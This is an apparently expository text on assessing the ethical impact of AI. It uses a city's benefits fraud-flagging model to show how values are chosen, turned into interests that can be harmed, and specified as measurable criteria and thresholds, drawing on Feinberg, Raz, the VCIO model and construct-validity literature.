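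The two positions overlap. In a note for researchers, Mantelero treats an AI system as acceptable only if it is consistent with both the rights of the people it affects and the values of the groups where it operates. Both sides can also accept the rule that ethical grounds may justify stopping a lawful system but never deploying an unlawful one. This doesn't settle who chooses the ethical values. A city is better placed to choose them than most firms because its elected council can adopt the list of values before officials see the model's results.

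### An order for choosing

For a single deployment, the following order makes good use of each source:

1. **Law, including fundamental rights.** List what applies, and stop if something prohibits the use.
2. **The code of the profession whose work the system takes over.** Add the duties that went with the task.
3. **A general list.** Go through it for omissions, and do the same with the organisation's own code.

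The assessor keeps a value if they can name someone on the list of affected people and something the system might do to that person that bears on the value. Otherwise, the assessor drops the value and records why.

Starting with the law can save a lot of work, since a prohibited system needs no further assessment. It also puts first the values that the city is least free to ignore. But an assessor who finds a system lawful may treat everything else as optional, so nobody should announce a verdict on a lawful system until the rest of the assessment is done.

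The professional code adds detail that neither a statute nor an AI list is likely to have. However, a profession writes its code for its own members and partly in its own interest. A system may also do something that no professional ever did. For example, the city's investigators used to pick files one at a time, while the model ranks all 10,000 applicants. The investigators' code covers the reason for opening a file, but it may contain nothing about scoring the other applicants.

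Assessors could reasonably start with the general list, before legal categories narrow their attention. But almost every value on such a list seems relevant to almost every system, so they may answer a hundred questions with equally little care. If the list comes at the end instead, it is quicker to use because the earlier steps have already covered most of it, but by then people may be tired of the exercise and treat it as a formality.

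The AI4People Institute recommends a different order: the Charter, EU rules and guidelines, local regulations, and finally sector guidelines and the company's own code. This order suits an inventory that an organisation draws up once and reuses for many systems, but an organisation assessing a single system would reach the sources closest to the work last.

In the benefits example, the law supplies equality, privacy, security of income and fair procedure, which includes reasons for a decision and a way to object. It also draws attention to the applicant's children. The investigators' code makes fair procedure more specific by requiring a reason for each investigation. ECP's nine principles add dignity, freedom (under autonomy), democratic control over the number of flags, and mental integrity, since weeks under suspicion can be hard on people. The city considers sustainability but drops it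 because a small model that scores 10,000 forms a year uses little energy. It records this reason next to the eight values it keeps, so that residents who disagree can object to the specific reason.

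## From a value to an interest that can be harmed

The city now has eight values on its form and a list of the people its model affects. It still can't check anything, because the word "dignity" next to the word "applicant" is not yet a question. ECP gets to a question by way of interests. Its reasoning takes up only a few sentences and leaves some parts unstated. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

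1. A value such as equality protects things that matter to people.
2. Acting against the value therefore generally sets back somebody's interests, directly or indirectly.
3. People can recognise a setback, such as rent paid late, more easily than a conflict with an abstract value.
4. So an assessor who wants to know whether a deployment respects a value should look for setbacks.

A harm does not prove that a value was violated. In an example from *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, a lover who falls out of love can make the other person's life worse without doing an injustice. Finding no harm clears the system only if the search was thorough and violations that harm nobody are rare.

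### What an interest is

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Feinberg explains an interest as a stake in something and a harm as the invasion of an interest. A person can want something without having a stake in it. For example, a football fan who has placed no bet may badly want the team to win, but a defeat only disappoints the fan.

Feinberg distinguishes welfare interests from ulterior interests. A welfare interest is an interest in something people need whatever their aims, such as health or enough money. An ulterior interest is an interest in one of those aims, such as raising a family or writing a book. A late benefit payment sets back a welfare interest, so the city can count it without knowing the applicant's plans. But if she gives up a training course to earn money during the wait, officials will find out only by asking her.

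The account also helps decide whose distress should be recorded on the form. According to Feinberg, one person can have a stake in another's well-being by depending on them, as the applicant's children do, or by loving them, as her mother presumably does. Pity for a stranger doesn't create a stake. A newspaper reader who is upset about the model may have a valid objection, but the city has not harmed that reader.

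In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) was concerned with what the criminal law may forbid, so he counted as harms only setbacks to interests that also wrong the person. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, quotes a later version of this definition, in which the harmful act must be faulty, lack an excuse or justification, and violate a right. Perry thinks these conditions belong to blame and liability. An act that damages someone's interests has harmed them, whether or not anybody behaved badly.

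An impact assessment should follow Perry. If only wrongful setbacks counted as harms, an official convinced that the investigations are justified could leave the harm column empty, and nobody else would get to weigh the six weeks.

### How interests support rights

The link from interests back to values is clearest for rights. Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, holds that a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason to hold somebody else to a duty. On this view, interests justify rights, which in turn justify duties. In the benefits example, the applicant's interest in having enough to live on supports a right to assistance, which supports the city's duty to decide within a reasonable time.

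This supports ECP's idea well, at least where a value takes the form of a right, because asking what the right is for leads to an interest. But not every interest is weighty enough to create an obligation. The applicant would benefit if the city paid her on the day she applied, and that hardly obliges the city to pay applicants before reading their applications.

Raz also argues that new circumstances can create new duties from an old right, so a right has no closed list of duties. He thinks, for example, that in a modern state with a complex bureaucracy, the right to political participation requires the government to publish its plans before it decides and its reasons afterwards. The right to an explanation may develop in the same way. It was easy to honour while an investigator chose each file, but once a model selects the files, the city may have to keep records it never needed before.

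Moving from values to interests can also make agreement easier. Raz observes that people can share conclusions about rights while disagreeing about the ultimate values behind them. The members of the city council can probably agree that a tenant needs the rent money by the first of the month, even if they never agree on what equality is.

### Worse off than what?

A setback leaves someone worse off, but Feinberg and Perry differ on what to compare the person's situation with. Feinberg compares it with what it would have been without the act, while Perry compares it with what it was before. Feinberg also describes a case that fits neither comparison, in which a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition, but by less than proper treatment would have. The patient is better off than before and than with no treatment, but worse off than the doctor's duty required.

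These comparisons give different answers for the city. Suppose unflagged applicants get their first payment two weeks after applying and flagged applicants get theirs after eight weeks, while the law allows the city five weeks. Suppose also that investigators used to pick 900 files a year by hand, and that those took eight weeks too.

| Applicant | Compared with before applying | Compared with selection by hand | Compared with the legal limit |
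|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags her, and investigators would have passed her over | No change: no benefit then, none during the wait | 6 weeks worse | 3 weeks worse |
| The model flags him, and investigators would have picked him too | No change | No change | 3 weeks worse |
| The model passes her over, and investigators would have picked her | No change | 6 weeks better | Paid in time |

Comparing total waiting times can hide all of this. If the model and the investigators would pick 300 of the same people, 600 applicants wait six weeks longer because of the model and another 600 wait six weeks less. The year's extra waiting is 5,400 weeks either way, even though the model has shifted 3,600 of those weeks from one group to the other.

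Each comparison can also mislead. Comparing applicants' situations with their past misses the harm to first-time applicants. Perry might dispute this, judging by his reply to Feinberg's example of a woman whose kidnapper keeps her from a beauty contest she would have won. Feinberg thinks she is no worse off than before, but Perry says she has lost an opportunity she already had. Similarly, a flagged applicant could count as having lost a place in the ordinary queue. But once lost opportunities count, the comparison with the past becomes much like the comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

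That comparison has a different flaw, which is that it misses harm that would have happened anyway. Perry imagines a fire that burns down a house just when a second fire would have reached it. On this test the first fire did no harm, which Perry finds plainly wrong. The city could likewise claim it did no harm if a national fraud office would have suspended the same payments. Finally, the legal limit is a good baseline only if the law is good. If the legislature extended the limit to eight weeks, nobody in the table would be worse off than the law allows, but the rent would be just as late.

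The comparison with the realistic alternative matters most in deciding whether to deploy the model, because it isolates the difference that the decision makes. The city should also record the comparison with what it owes people, since its old practice may have been unacceptable too. The comparison with the past is useful mainly for people who already receive the benefit and reapply, because a flag interrupts payments they live on.

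It is also better to record each interest separately than to offset gains in one against losses in another. In another of Feinberg's cases, a careless taxi driver has an accident in which the passenger breaks a leg, misses a flight and so escapes a fatal plane crash. Feinberg thought that a person's interests add up to a single interest, which seems to imply that the driver did the passenger a favour. Perry rejects adding them up this way. Similarly, an investigator may discover that a flagged applicant qualifies for an extra allowance, which leaves the applicant better off over the year, but she still couldn't pay the rent in March.

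### A form for the assessor

Once the comparison is in place, we can translate a value into an interest by answering five questions. Here are the answers for two of the city's values, assuming that investigators sometimes phone an applicant's employer.

| Question | Security of income | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interest? | A flagged applicant without savings, and her two children: having the rent money on time | The same applicant: keeping her claim from her employer |
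| Set back by what mechanism? | Payment stops at the flag and starts only when an investigator clears the file | An investigator phones the employer to check her working hours |
| Compared with what? | Selection by hand, which would have passed her over, and the five-week limit | Selection by hand, after which nobody would have phoned |
| For how long? | Six weeks without the money, and possibly months of arrears | As long as she works there |
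| Reversible by whom? | The city can pay what it owes and the landlord can waive the late fee, but neither can easily undo an eviction | Nobody: the city can stop phoning, but the employer already knows |

The answer about the mechanism is often the most useful one. In both columns, the damage comes from the city's procedures rather than the score itself. A city rule stops the money, and the employer finds out because investigators routinely phone. The city could keep the model but pay people during the investigation and ask for payslips instead of phoning. An assessor who wrote only "the algorithm harms applicants" would probably miss both remedies.

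It can be hard to think of harms other than lost money when facing an empty form. A taxonomy helps with that. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 computing publications for *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023) and sorted the harms they found into five groups:

- **Representational harms,** in which a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. The city's software might label files "probable fraud" mostly in one neighbourhood.
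- **Allocative harms,** in which people lose money or opportunities. The six-week delay is one.
- **Quality-of-service harms,** in which a system works less well for some people. Applicants who read the language poorly may struggle with the online objection form.
- **Interpersonal harms,** which include lost privacy, lost control and damage to health. The phone call to the employer belongs here.
- **Social system harms,** which affect politics, culture, the economy or the environment. Residents might stop trusting the benefits office.

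The groups overlap, and they cover only what researchers had written about. An assessor can use them as prompts, taking one affected person at a time and asking whether anything in each group could happen to them.

### Whether people agree about harm

ECP's reasoning depends on harms being easier to recognise than violations of values. Experimental evidence suggests that this is true for extreme cases but much less so for those in between. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 messages to an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), assuming the assistant would answer helpfully. A few clearly harmless messages, added as a check, averaged 7, and a few clearly harmful ones averaged 92. Raters disagreed most about messages of moderate to fairly high harmfulness.

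A message's topic explained 27 percent of the variation in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits, partly because most of the variation was between messages, which left little for traits to explain. Individuals still differed consistently. The language model GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points when it was given 100 of that person's other ratings, compared with about 25 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. A city panel that matches the population in age and education could therefore still miss much of the disagreement about what is harmful.

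Other things being equal, messages also received higher ratings if they involved crime, self-harm or danger to children, and lower ratings if they involved psychological or social harm. If the city's officials have the same tendency, they will take missed rent more seriously than weeks under suspicion, though some applicants would rank the two the other way round.

These figures don't show how often people disagree about harm in general, because Li and colleagues selected borderline messages. The raters also judged messages to a chatbot, which is very different from judging how a city treats people. Still, translating values into interests will probably move some of the disagreement instead of ending it. Two officials who fill in the form can agree that the applicant waited six weeks and that her employer found out, and still disagree about how bad that is, though this is an improvement on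 disagreeing about the word "equality".

### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

A more fundamental problem is that some violations don't seem to harm anyone. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses a case from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein. Ripstein lets himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the lock, and naps in your bed in lint-free pyjamas and a hairnet, leaving everything clean. You are no worse off, but he has clearly wronged you.

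AI systems can easily produce such cases. Suppose the city's software stores the words "probable fraudster" next to 900 names, in a field that nobody ever reads. Or suppose a default setting lets every case handler open every applicant's bank statements, but none ever does. Nobody waits longer or loses money, so the form stays empty. Applicants could reasonably object to both, and philosophers who regard domination as a kind of unfreedom would object to the power over the bank statements even if nobody ever used it.

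One possible solution is David Owens's proposal that people have an interest in it being wrong for others to act without their consent. Healey finds this unhelpful because it assumes what it should explain. Anyone could claim that a man on another continent has an interest in your not singing a nursery rhyme, but the claim explains nothing until we know how your singing makes his life worse.

An interest in controlling one's own home or data is more plausible, and an intruder sets it back even if nothing else happens. Healey has some sympathy for this reply but doubts that such an interest exists in every case. Perry treats deliberate indignity as a special kind of harm. That would cover a label chosen to insult applicants, but perhaps not one that a programmer copied from a template.

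Widening the notion of an interest can make harm harder to observe. Expressing values as interests was originally attractive because late rent is easier to observe than inequality. If the applicant has an interest in nobody being *able* to read her bank statements, the default setting does set that interest back, but nothing in her life will show it. The assessor has to inspect the access settings, and so checks a rule instead of a person's situation. A very wide notion of interests removes the exceptions that ECP's claim has under a narrow one, but it also leaves the claim of little help to the assessor.

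Healey's own answer is that interests help justify the principles that determine whether an act wrongs someone. He illustrates this with T. M. Scanlon's theory, in which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. I can reasonably reject a principle that lets others use my bed whenever they like, because of my interests in privacy and autonomy. I am then entitled to expect others to stay out of it, and anyone who gets in wrongs me, even if none of my interests suffers on that occasion. Raz's account also allows for this. He points out that people can have rights that do them no good overall, such as ownership of property that is more trouble than it is worth.

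This answer is the easiest to use in an assessment, because it only adds a sixth question to the form: which rule protecting this interest does the deployment break, even if nobody suffers? For the bank statements, the rule might be that only the case handler in charge of a file may open them. The city can check compliance by listing the accounts with access.

### Small harms and shared values

Some harms are too small for anyone to report. If the model needs an extra page of answers that takes each applicant 12 minutes, 10,000 applicants will spend 2,000 hours on it every year. Other harms are large but can be detected only as a change in probability. If a change to the model raises the risk of a wrong flag by a tenth of a percentage point for 5,000 applicants, about five more people will wait six weeks, and none of them can know that the change was the reason.

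One remedy is to add the number of people affected to the form and multiply the harm to each person by that number. This works well for the five extra flags, since each of those people suffers a serious harm. It works less well for the 2,000 hours, because it is far from clear that any amount of mild annoyance is as bad as one eviction. The city can at least record the total so that decision-makers see it.

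Democracy is harder to express as an interest that can be harmed. If the council never chose the number of flags and left it at the supplier's default, it is difficult to name a resident who is worse off as a result. One could count every resident's interest in living under decisions made by elected people, but that interest is slight for any single resident and would look trivial next to missed rent.

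Raz offers a better way to list it, because in his view a right can matter partly because it benefits people other than its holder. Journalists are allowed to protect their sources because their interest in gathering information serves the public. Common law courts likewise tend to defend free speech by its benefit to everyone, not only to the speaker. The city can therefore list the council's power to set the number of flags and justify it by what that power does for residents in general. Raz also accepts that groups can hold rights.

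Even so, it may be a mistake to look for a beneficiary behind every value. Feinberg distinguishes being good from being well off. A contented scoundrel has a bad character but is not harmed by it, and Feinberg thinks pretending otherwise adds no clarity. Perhaps a city that lets a default setting determine its policy is worse governed even if no resident loses by it. If so, the assessor should list democracy as a value in its own right and use the sixth question, rather than invent someone who was harmed.

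### Assessing the effect on a right directly

Article 27 of the AI Act raises the same difficulty, since its fourth element concerns "specific risks of harm". In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) argue that under this wording, deployers assess fundamental rights only indirectly. The deployer describes the situations in which it will use the system and estimates the risk of breaching a legal obligation that applies in each one. They propose adding a direct assessment, in which the deployer decides whether each situation promotes a given right, "demotes" it by hindering its realisation, or does neither.

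Their example is a university that allocates scholarships with AI. If the university asks for students' consent and stores little data, the use promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity. If it skips consent but openly selects students with low incomes, the use promotes social assistance and demotes privacy. If it skips consent and selects by academic performance, the use promotes merit and demotes privacy. The assessor can record that the use demotes privacy without finding a student who suffered from the missing consent. In the same way, the city could record that open access to bank statements demotes privacy, even if nobody ever looks at them.

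Ferrigno and colleagues then turn these judgements into a score. The assessor ranks the rights at stake in a situation, and the right ranked *x* out of *y* is worth *y*/*x* points. The score is the total points of the rights that prevail in the situation minus the total points of those it demotes.

Suppose the city's system handles data impeccably but delays income, and that these are the only two rights at stake. If security of income ranks first, it is worth 2 points and data protection 1, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. If data protection ranks first, the score is 2 − 1 = +1, although nothing has changed for any applicant. A six-day delay would also score the same as a six-week delay. The ranking is open to argument, and Ferrigno and colleagues say it holds only for a particular situation, so the score shouldn't carry much weight without the reasons behind it.

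The direct method is better at finding violations without victims, but it is less concrete. Two officials could disagree about whether the model demotes equality, just as they disagreed about whether it respects equality. The harm form requires them to name a person, a mechanism and a number of weeks. It therefore makes sense to fill in the harm form first and then go through the rights directly, looking for anything the form missed. Article 27 allows this because its opening words require an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, and the risks of harm are only one of the assessment's six elements.

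## From a possible harm to a criterion that can be checked

The harm form produces sentences such as "the city may wrongly delay applicants". Nobody can check this yet, because "wrongly" could mean several things. In the earlier example, flagged applicants wait eight weeks, and the law allows five. If "wrongly" means later than the law allows, the city wrongly delays all 900 flagged applicants. If it means that the applicant's papers were in order, the number is lower, and the city learns it only after the investigations. If it means that nobody had a stated reason to suspect the applicant, the number depends on what investigators wrote in the files. Someone has to choose a meaning, then decide how to count the cases and what number would be too high.

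### The four levels of VCIO

The VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators, observables) puts these decisions in order. It comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). The German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group, which included computer scientists, philosophers and engineers.

The four terms mean the same here as in the table of terms at the beginning. The model needs indicators because people usually can't see directly whether a system meets a criterion. The group worked out tables for transparency, justice and accountability, with graded answers. One complete row from the transparency table looks like this:

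| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Disclosure of the origin of data sets |
| Indicator | Is there documentation of where the data came from? |
| Observable, best answer | Yes, full logs of training and operating data, with version control |
| Observable, middle answer | Yes, but an intermediary such as the data supplier keeps the logs |
| Observable, worst answer | No logs and no control over the data |

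The city would get the middle answer if its supplier kept the records of past applications used to train the model. That would help an auditor trace an error back to an old file, but a flagged applicant would learn nothing about her own case. Another indicator in the same table is more relevant to her. It covers who has access to information about the data and the model, with answers ranging from everyone to nobody.

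Most criteria need several indicators, and one indicator can serve several criteria. The group regards indicators as necessary conditions, so the city can't drop one because it does well on another. But a strong answer may make up for a middling one, unless the weaker answer crosses an agreed limit, which the group calls a "killer" effect.

When two criteria share an indicator, the same correct reading can be good under one and bad under the other. The group borrows an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, in which some people use a lake for drinking water and others use it for fishing. They all want good water quality, but those who drink the water judge it by whether it is fit to drink, and those who fish judge it by whether it feeds the fish. The phosphate level is an indicator for both criteria, and a lower level is better for drinking water than for the fish. Measuring phosphate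 more precisely would not resolve this conflict.

The number of months for which the city stores the data behind each flag affects both fair procedure and privacy. Storing the data for 24 months instead of six is worse for privacy, but it lets an applicant who objects late still find out what happened. The assessor should enter the number under both values and leave the choice between them to the weighing stage.

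### Norms and design requirements

Engineers who design for values use a similar scheme. According to Delft Design for Values (2018), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy in 2013, in which engineers translate values into norms and norms into design requirements. In one of his examples, the design of a chicken house, animal welfare could be the value, enough living space a norm, and a minimum area per hen a requirement. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, applies the scheme to autonomy. One norm is not to steer users' decisions, and the requirements include showing users their options with the pros and cons of each.

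Each level of the hierarchy makes the one above it more specific and exists for its sake. A simple test of any requirement is therefore whether someone can name the value it serves. If nobody can do this for a four-page closing form that the city requires investigators to complete, the city can probably drop the form.

Requirements and indicators are easy to confuse. That the software shows the investigator which entries raised the score is a requirement, and it belongs in the supplier's contract. The supplier could meet it while investigators never look at the screen with those entries, so the assessment needs an indicator, such as the share of cases in which the investigator opened that screen.

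Van de Poel also distinguishes between conceptualising and specifying a value, in slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. Conceptualising a value clarifies what it means in general, while specifying it makes it definite enough to guide decisions in one context. The city can take a general account of transparency from a philosopher, but specifying it requires someone who knows what benefit letters look like and when rent is due.

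Specification has a longer history in medical ethics, where doctors face principles that are too general or that conflict. They can treat a principle as a rule and deduce the answer, or balance the principles against each other, which depends heavily on intuition. In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed instead to narrow a norm step by step, adding who must do what, when and by what means, until it is clear what to do.

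Suppose the city accepts both "decide within a reasonable time" and "check doubtful applications thoroughly". The two norms conflict when a thorough check takes eight weeks. The city could specify the first norm as "decide within five weeks, or pay an advance until the check is complete". Investigators can then take the time they need without leaving applicants without money, and the city doesn't have to decide whether speed matters more than thoroughness in general.

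### What justifies a choice

In all three accounts, the lower levels cannot be deduced from the higher ones. A council member could accept the value of transparency, know every fact about the city's model, and still reject a 14-day deadline for explaining a flag without contradicting herself. The AI Ethics Impact Group concludes that choosing a criterion or an indicator is as much a normative decision as choosing a value. An engineer who picks a metric is therefore making policy, whether or not anyone asked them to.

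*Specifying Specification* objects to this contrast, arguing that specification, once fully spelled out, looks surprisingly similar to deduction as legal theorists understand it. The objection is partly right. If the city adds the premise that a reason must arrive while the applicant can still act on it, a deadline follows by arithmetic. But the argument then depends mostly on that premise, which doesn't follow from the word "transparency". The objection is a good reason to write such premises down, so that people can dispute them.

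*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* raises a more radical doubt by defending the uncodifiability thesis, the view that nobody can fully set out how moral properties depend on non-moral ones. If so, even a long list of specified norms will miss some cases. This is a reason for the city to give case handlers a way to report problems that no indicator covers.

*From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) contrasts two ways to justify a criterion when deduction can't. In a consultative approach, experts collect people's views and then do the analysis themselves. Their conclusion is justified if it coheres with the relevant principles, facts and judgements about other cases. In a dialogical approach, the people concerned take part in the analysis, and the justification comes from their agreement or from the democratic authority of the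 procedure.

Taddeo and colleagues prefer the dialogical approach for military AI and build a three-step method on it. An independent board, with members from the armed forces, technology providers and civil society, carries out the steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The board divides the system's life, from procurement to retirement, into steps at which it can identify ethical risks and the people accountable for them.
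2. **Interpretation.** It interprets each principle by its purpose, much as a constitutional court might, and derives requirements for each step. Before design begins, for instance, there might have to be an analysis of ethical risks and a procedure for overriding the system.
3. **Balancing.** It decides which principle takes priority under which conditions, and how strictly a system must meet each requirement. A gap in responsibility does more damage in a weapon than in a supply system, so the board would tolerate less of it there.

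There are three reasons for making the board independent. People inside an organisation may choose the most convenient reading of a principle, and organisations may push hard ethical decisions onto employees who lack the expertise for them. Both could easily happen in a benefits office. An independent board may also convince staff that the organisation's interest in ethics is more than superficial. However, Taddeo and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical requirements rather than a real board's results, so it is unclear how often the members of such a board would agree.

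Few cities could convene one for every model. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, on applying van de Poel's scheme to a set of values for digital cities, considers a less demanding option, in which a small group does the translation and records its reasons, perhaps in a public online document that others can add to. The benefits city could combine the approaches by having officials draft the chain, asking flagged applicants to criticise it, and having the council adopt the criteria and thresholds. The city should also check that the criteria are consistent with its other judgments. If the council would never accept a criterion for files that investigators pick by hand, it needs a reason to accept it for the model.

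### Whether the number measures the concept

Even a well-justified criterion is of little use if the indicator measures something else. Social scientists have long had this problem with concepts such as democracy and social class. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2002) urges political scientists to keep disputes about a concept separate from questions about how to measure it. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) distinguishes four levels that correspond closely to those of VCIO: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements. Wallach and her colleagues observe that people in machine learning tend to jump from the background concept to the measurement instrument. The two officials who checked the city's model for equality likewise went straight from the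 value to the data.

The risk here is poor construct validity. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to capture, and a construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes seven aspects of construct validity and also discusses reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity still gets little attention in the evaluation of AI. An assessor without statistical training can run at least three checks.

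Measuring again should give the same result if nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe how the British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. A claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and get too little benefit. Moving the window by a few days would have exposed the error. In the example of the benefits city, two people could independently sort the same 50 letters into those that give a specific reason and those that don't. If they often disagree, "specific" needs a better definition.

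**A measure can miss part of a harm or reflect something else.** American health care programmes used patients' expected costs to identify those with the greatest needs. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. In one model, only 18 percent of the patients selected for extra help were Black. The city would make a similar mistake if it measured wrong flags by counting successful objections. That count would leave out people who were wrongly flagged but never objected, perhaps because they couldn't follow the form.

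**A measure can be checked against separate evidence.** Researchers found the problem with using health costs partly by comparing costs with patients' actual health, which the model did not use. The city could have an experienced investigator re-examine a random sample of flagged files and compare the results with the objections. The second source must be independent of the first, because two models that both treat arrests as a measure of crime will probably agree with each other, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

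A metric can pass all three checks and still measure the wrong thing for its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness metrics are actually disagreements about what fairness is, which testing a metric cannot settle.

### A chain for transparency

The city might start with transparency and work towards a threshold, the result at which a criterion counts as met. Suppose its letters to flagged applicants currently contain only the sentence "Your application requires further checks."

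| Level | The city's choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Transparency, as part of fair procedure | The law and the investigators' code both require reasons |
| Principle | The city tells people why it is holding up their money | A general description of the model explains no particular flag |
| Interest and harm | An applicant who doesn't know what is in doubt cannot clear it up, and waits all six extra weeks | Someone who knows that a payslip is missing can send it |
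| Criterion | Flagged applicants learn what is in doubt early enough to settle it within the legal limit | A later explanation comes too late for the rent |
| First indicator | Days from the application to a letter naming the doubtful item | The date and content of each letter are on file |
| First threshold | At most 14 days, for every applicant | Five weeks, minus the three it takes to settle the doubt |
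| Second indicator | Share of recipients who can explain what they should send | A letter can be prompt and incomprehensible |
| Second threshold | At least 90 percent | Advisers can phone the remaining 10 percent |

The first threshold assumes that an applicant needs a week to find the missing paper and that an investigator needs two weeks to check it and release the money. That leaves 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 weeks for the letter. If investigators worked faster, the letter could come later. Anyone who thinks a week is too short for the applicant can propose a different figure.

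The second threshold depends on how many people the city can help when they don't understand the letter. Its advisers have time for 90 calls a year from such people, which is 10 percent of 900. A city with fewer advisers would need a higher threshold, because more of its applicants would have to rely on the letter alone.

Suppose the city tries out the new letters on 200 flagged applicants, whom it pays on time during the trial. The letters take 11 days to arrive on average, but 24 of them take longer than 14. At that rate, 108 people a year would get their explanation too late. Of the 200 recipients, 166 (83 percent) can explain what to send. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 77 and 88 percent, so the letters miss the second threshold too. If the trial had included only 60 people and found the same percentage, the range would have been about 72 to 91 percent, which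 is too wide to tell whether the letters meet the threshold.

A letter could still be prompt and clear but give the wrong reason, for instance because the software only estimates afterwards what raised the score. Applicants would then send a payslip that makes no difference. To check for this, the city could take a sample of files, correct the item named in each letter and run the model again. If the flag usually stays, the letters are not giving the real reason for it. The criterion could rule out models that provide no usable reasons, and the council should know that before adopting it.

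### Later variants

The 2020 tables list each value separately, which can hide how closely values are connected. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) arrange values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as privacy and security, share a motive, and values on opposite sides, such as privacy and explainability, tend to conflict. The city could use the circle to spot conflicts like the one over its stored data before they arise.

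Yurrita and colleagues also replace VCIO's indicators and observables with three kinds of "manifestation": measurable quantities, practices during development or use, and documents on how people can use a system. They then match each kind with ways of communicating it to different groups, because they want the assessment to start a debate and consider VCIO too deterministic for that.

In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) place principles between values and criteria. They treat a value as a desirable state and a principle as a guide to action, so they class transparency and privacy as principles under the broader values of understanding, justice and well-being. This makes the steps from value to criterion easier to follow, though the city still has to choose its criteria.

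Their treatment of serious failures matters more in practice. A 2022 revision of VCIO introduced negative anchor indicators. A system that gets the worst grade on one of these fails the whole criterion. Martin and colleagues argue that a middling grade should sometimes be enough for failure, and that the failure should sometimes extend to the whole value. They imagine a robot that searches for people in a radiation emergency and has a 50 percent chance of detecting people of colour, compared with 95 percent for others. Good grades on other indicators shouldn't make up for that. In an app that swaps faces in holiday photos, they think a comparable flaw could reasonably lower the overall grade without deciding it. In the benefits city, the 14-day letter would be a sensible negative anchor, since good documentation of the model doesn't help someone who learns too late what to send.

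They also point out that one system may need different standards for different people. An investigator needs to know how reliable the score is, while an applicant needs to know why the model flagged her. A single transparency grade could hide the system's failure to meet one of these needs.

The most extensive attempt to work with real organisations is AIOLIA, an EU-funded project. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) covers six of the project's uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, safety checks on car software and deepfake therapy for grief. Academic and industrial partners identified the relevant principles, divided them into components, listed practical measures for each and reviewed the result. The final list had 12 principles, 37 components and 175 measures (101 technical and 74 organisational).

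The levels were not consistent. Human oversight was a principle in one case and a component of accountability in another, and transparency also appeared as a part of privacy and of autonomy. Bayerl and colleagues conclude that a tidy framework of principles "is an illusion". That seems right, but the overlap is less of a problem for an assessor than it sounds. The city's letter serves fair procedure, security of income and probably dignity, so the city can measure the letter once and refer to the result under all three.

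The partners also noticed that data scientists tend to choose technical measures and lawyers tend to choose governance rules, so the list depends partly on who is on the team. The measures come mainly from interviews, workshops and earlier research, so they are good evidence of what practitioners consider feasible, but not of what protects people.

### Where the chain breaks

The most common failure is probably an indicator that records paperwork instead of effects. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that checking only an organisation's processes invites "fig leaf" behaviour, especially from companies with large compliance departments. Yet many of its own indicators record only paperwork. One indicator, under justice, is whether anyone has identified and assessed trade-offs, and the best answer is a regular external assessment. The city could commission one every year without changing any of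 its letters. Similarly, Yurrita and colleagues list seven manifestations of privacy, and none measures what happened to anyone's data. All seven are documents, procedures or techniques, such as a consent form or a statement of how long the city keeps the data.

Paperwork indicators are still useful because there are few effects to measure before deployment, and an outsider can easily verify that a document exists. Bayerl and colleagues recommend marking measures for an unfinished system as preliminary and revisiting them once the system is in use. The city could also pair each paperwork indicator with one that would get worse if applicants were worse off. For example, it could check whether it sends a letter with reasons and whether recipients can explain what to send.

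Other indicators work at first but become less accurate over time. Suppose the city does use objections as a rough sign of wrong flags, and then moves the objection form online. Objections fall by half because some people can't find the form, and the model seems to have improved when it hasn't changed. Staff can also cause this drift without bad intent. If the 14 days start when an application is "complete", a busy office may begin to treat more applications as incomplete, and its figures will improve while applicants wait longer. Repeating the comparison with separate evidence every year, and after each change in procedure, should catch most of this drift. Some changes in a measurement are real, though. Jacobs and Wallach note that a person's measured height may fall over the years because people do get shorter.

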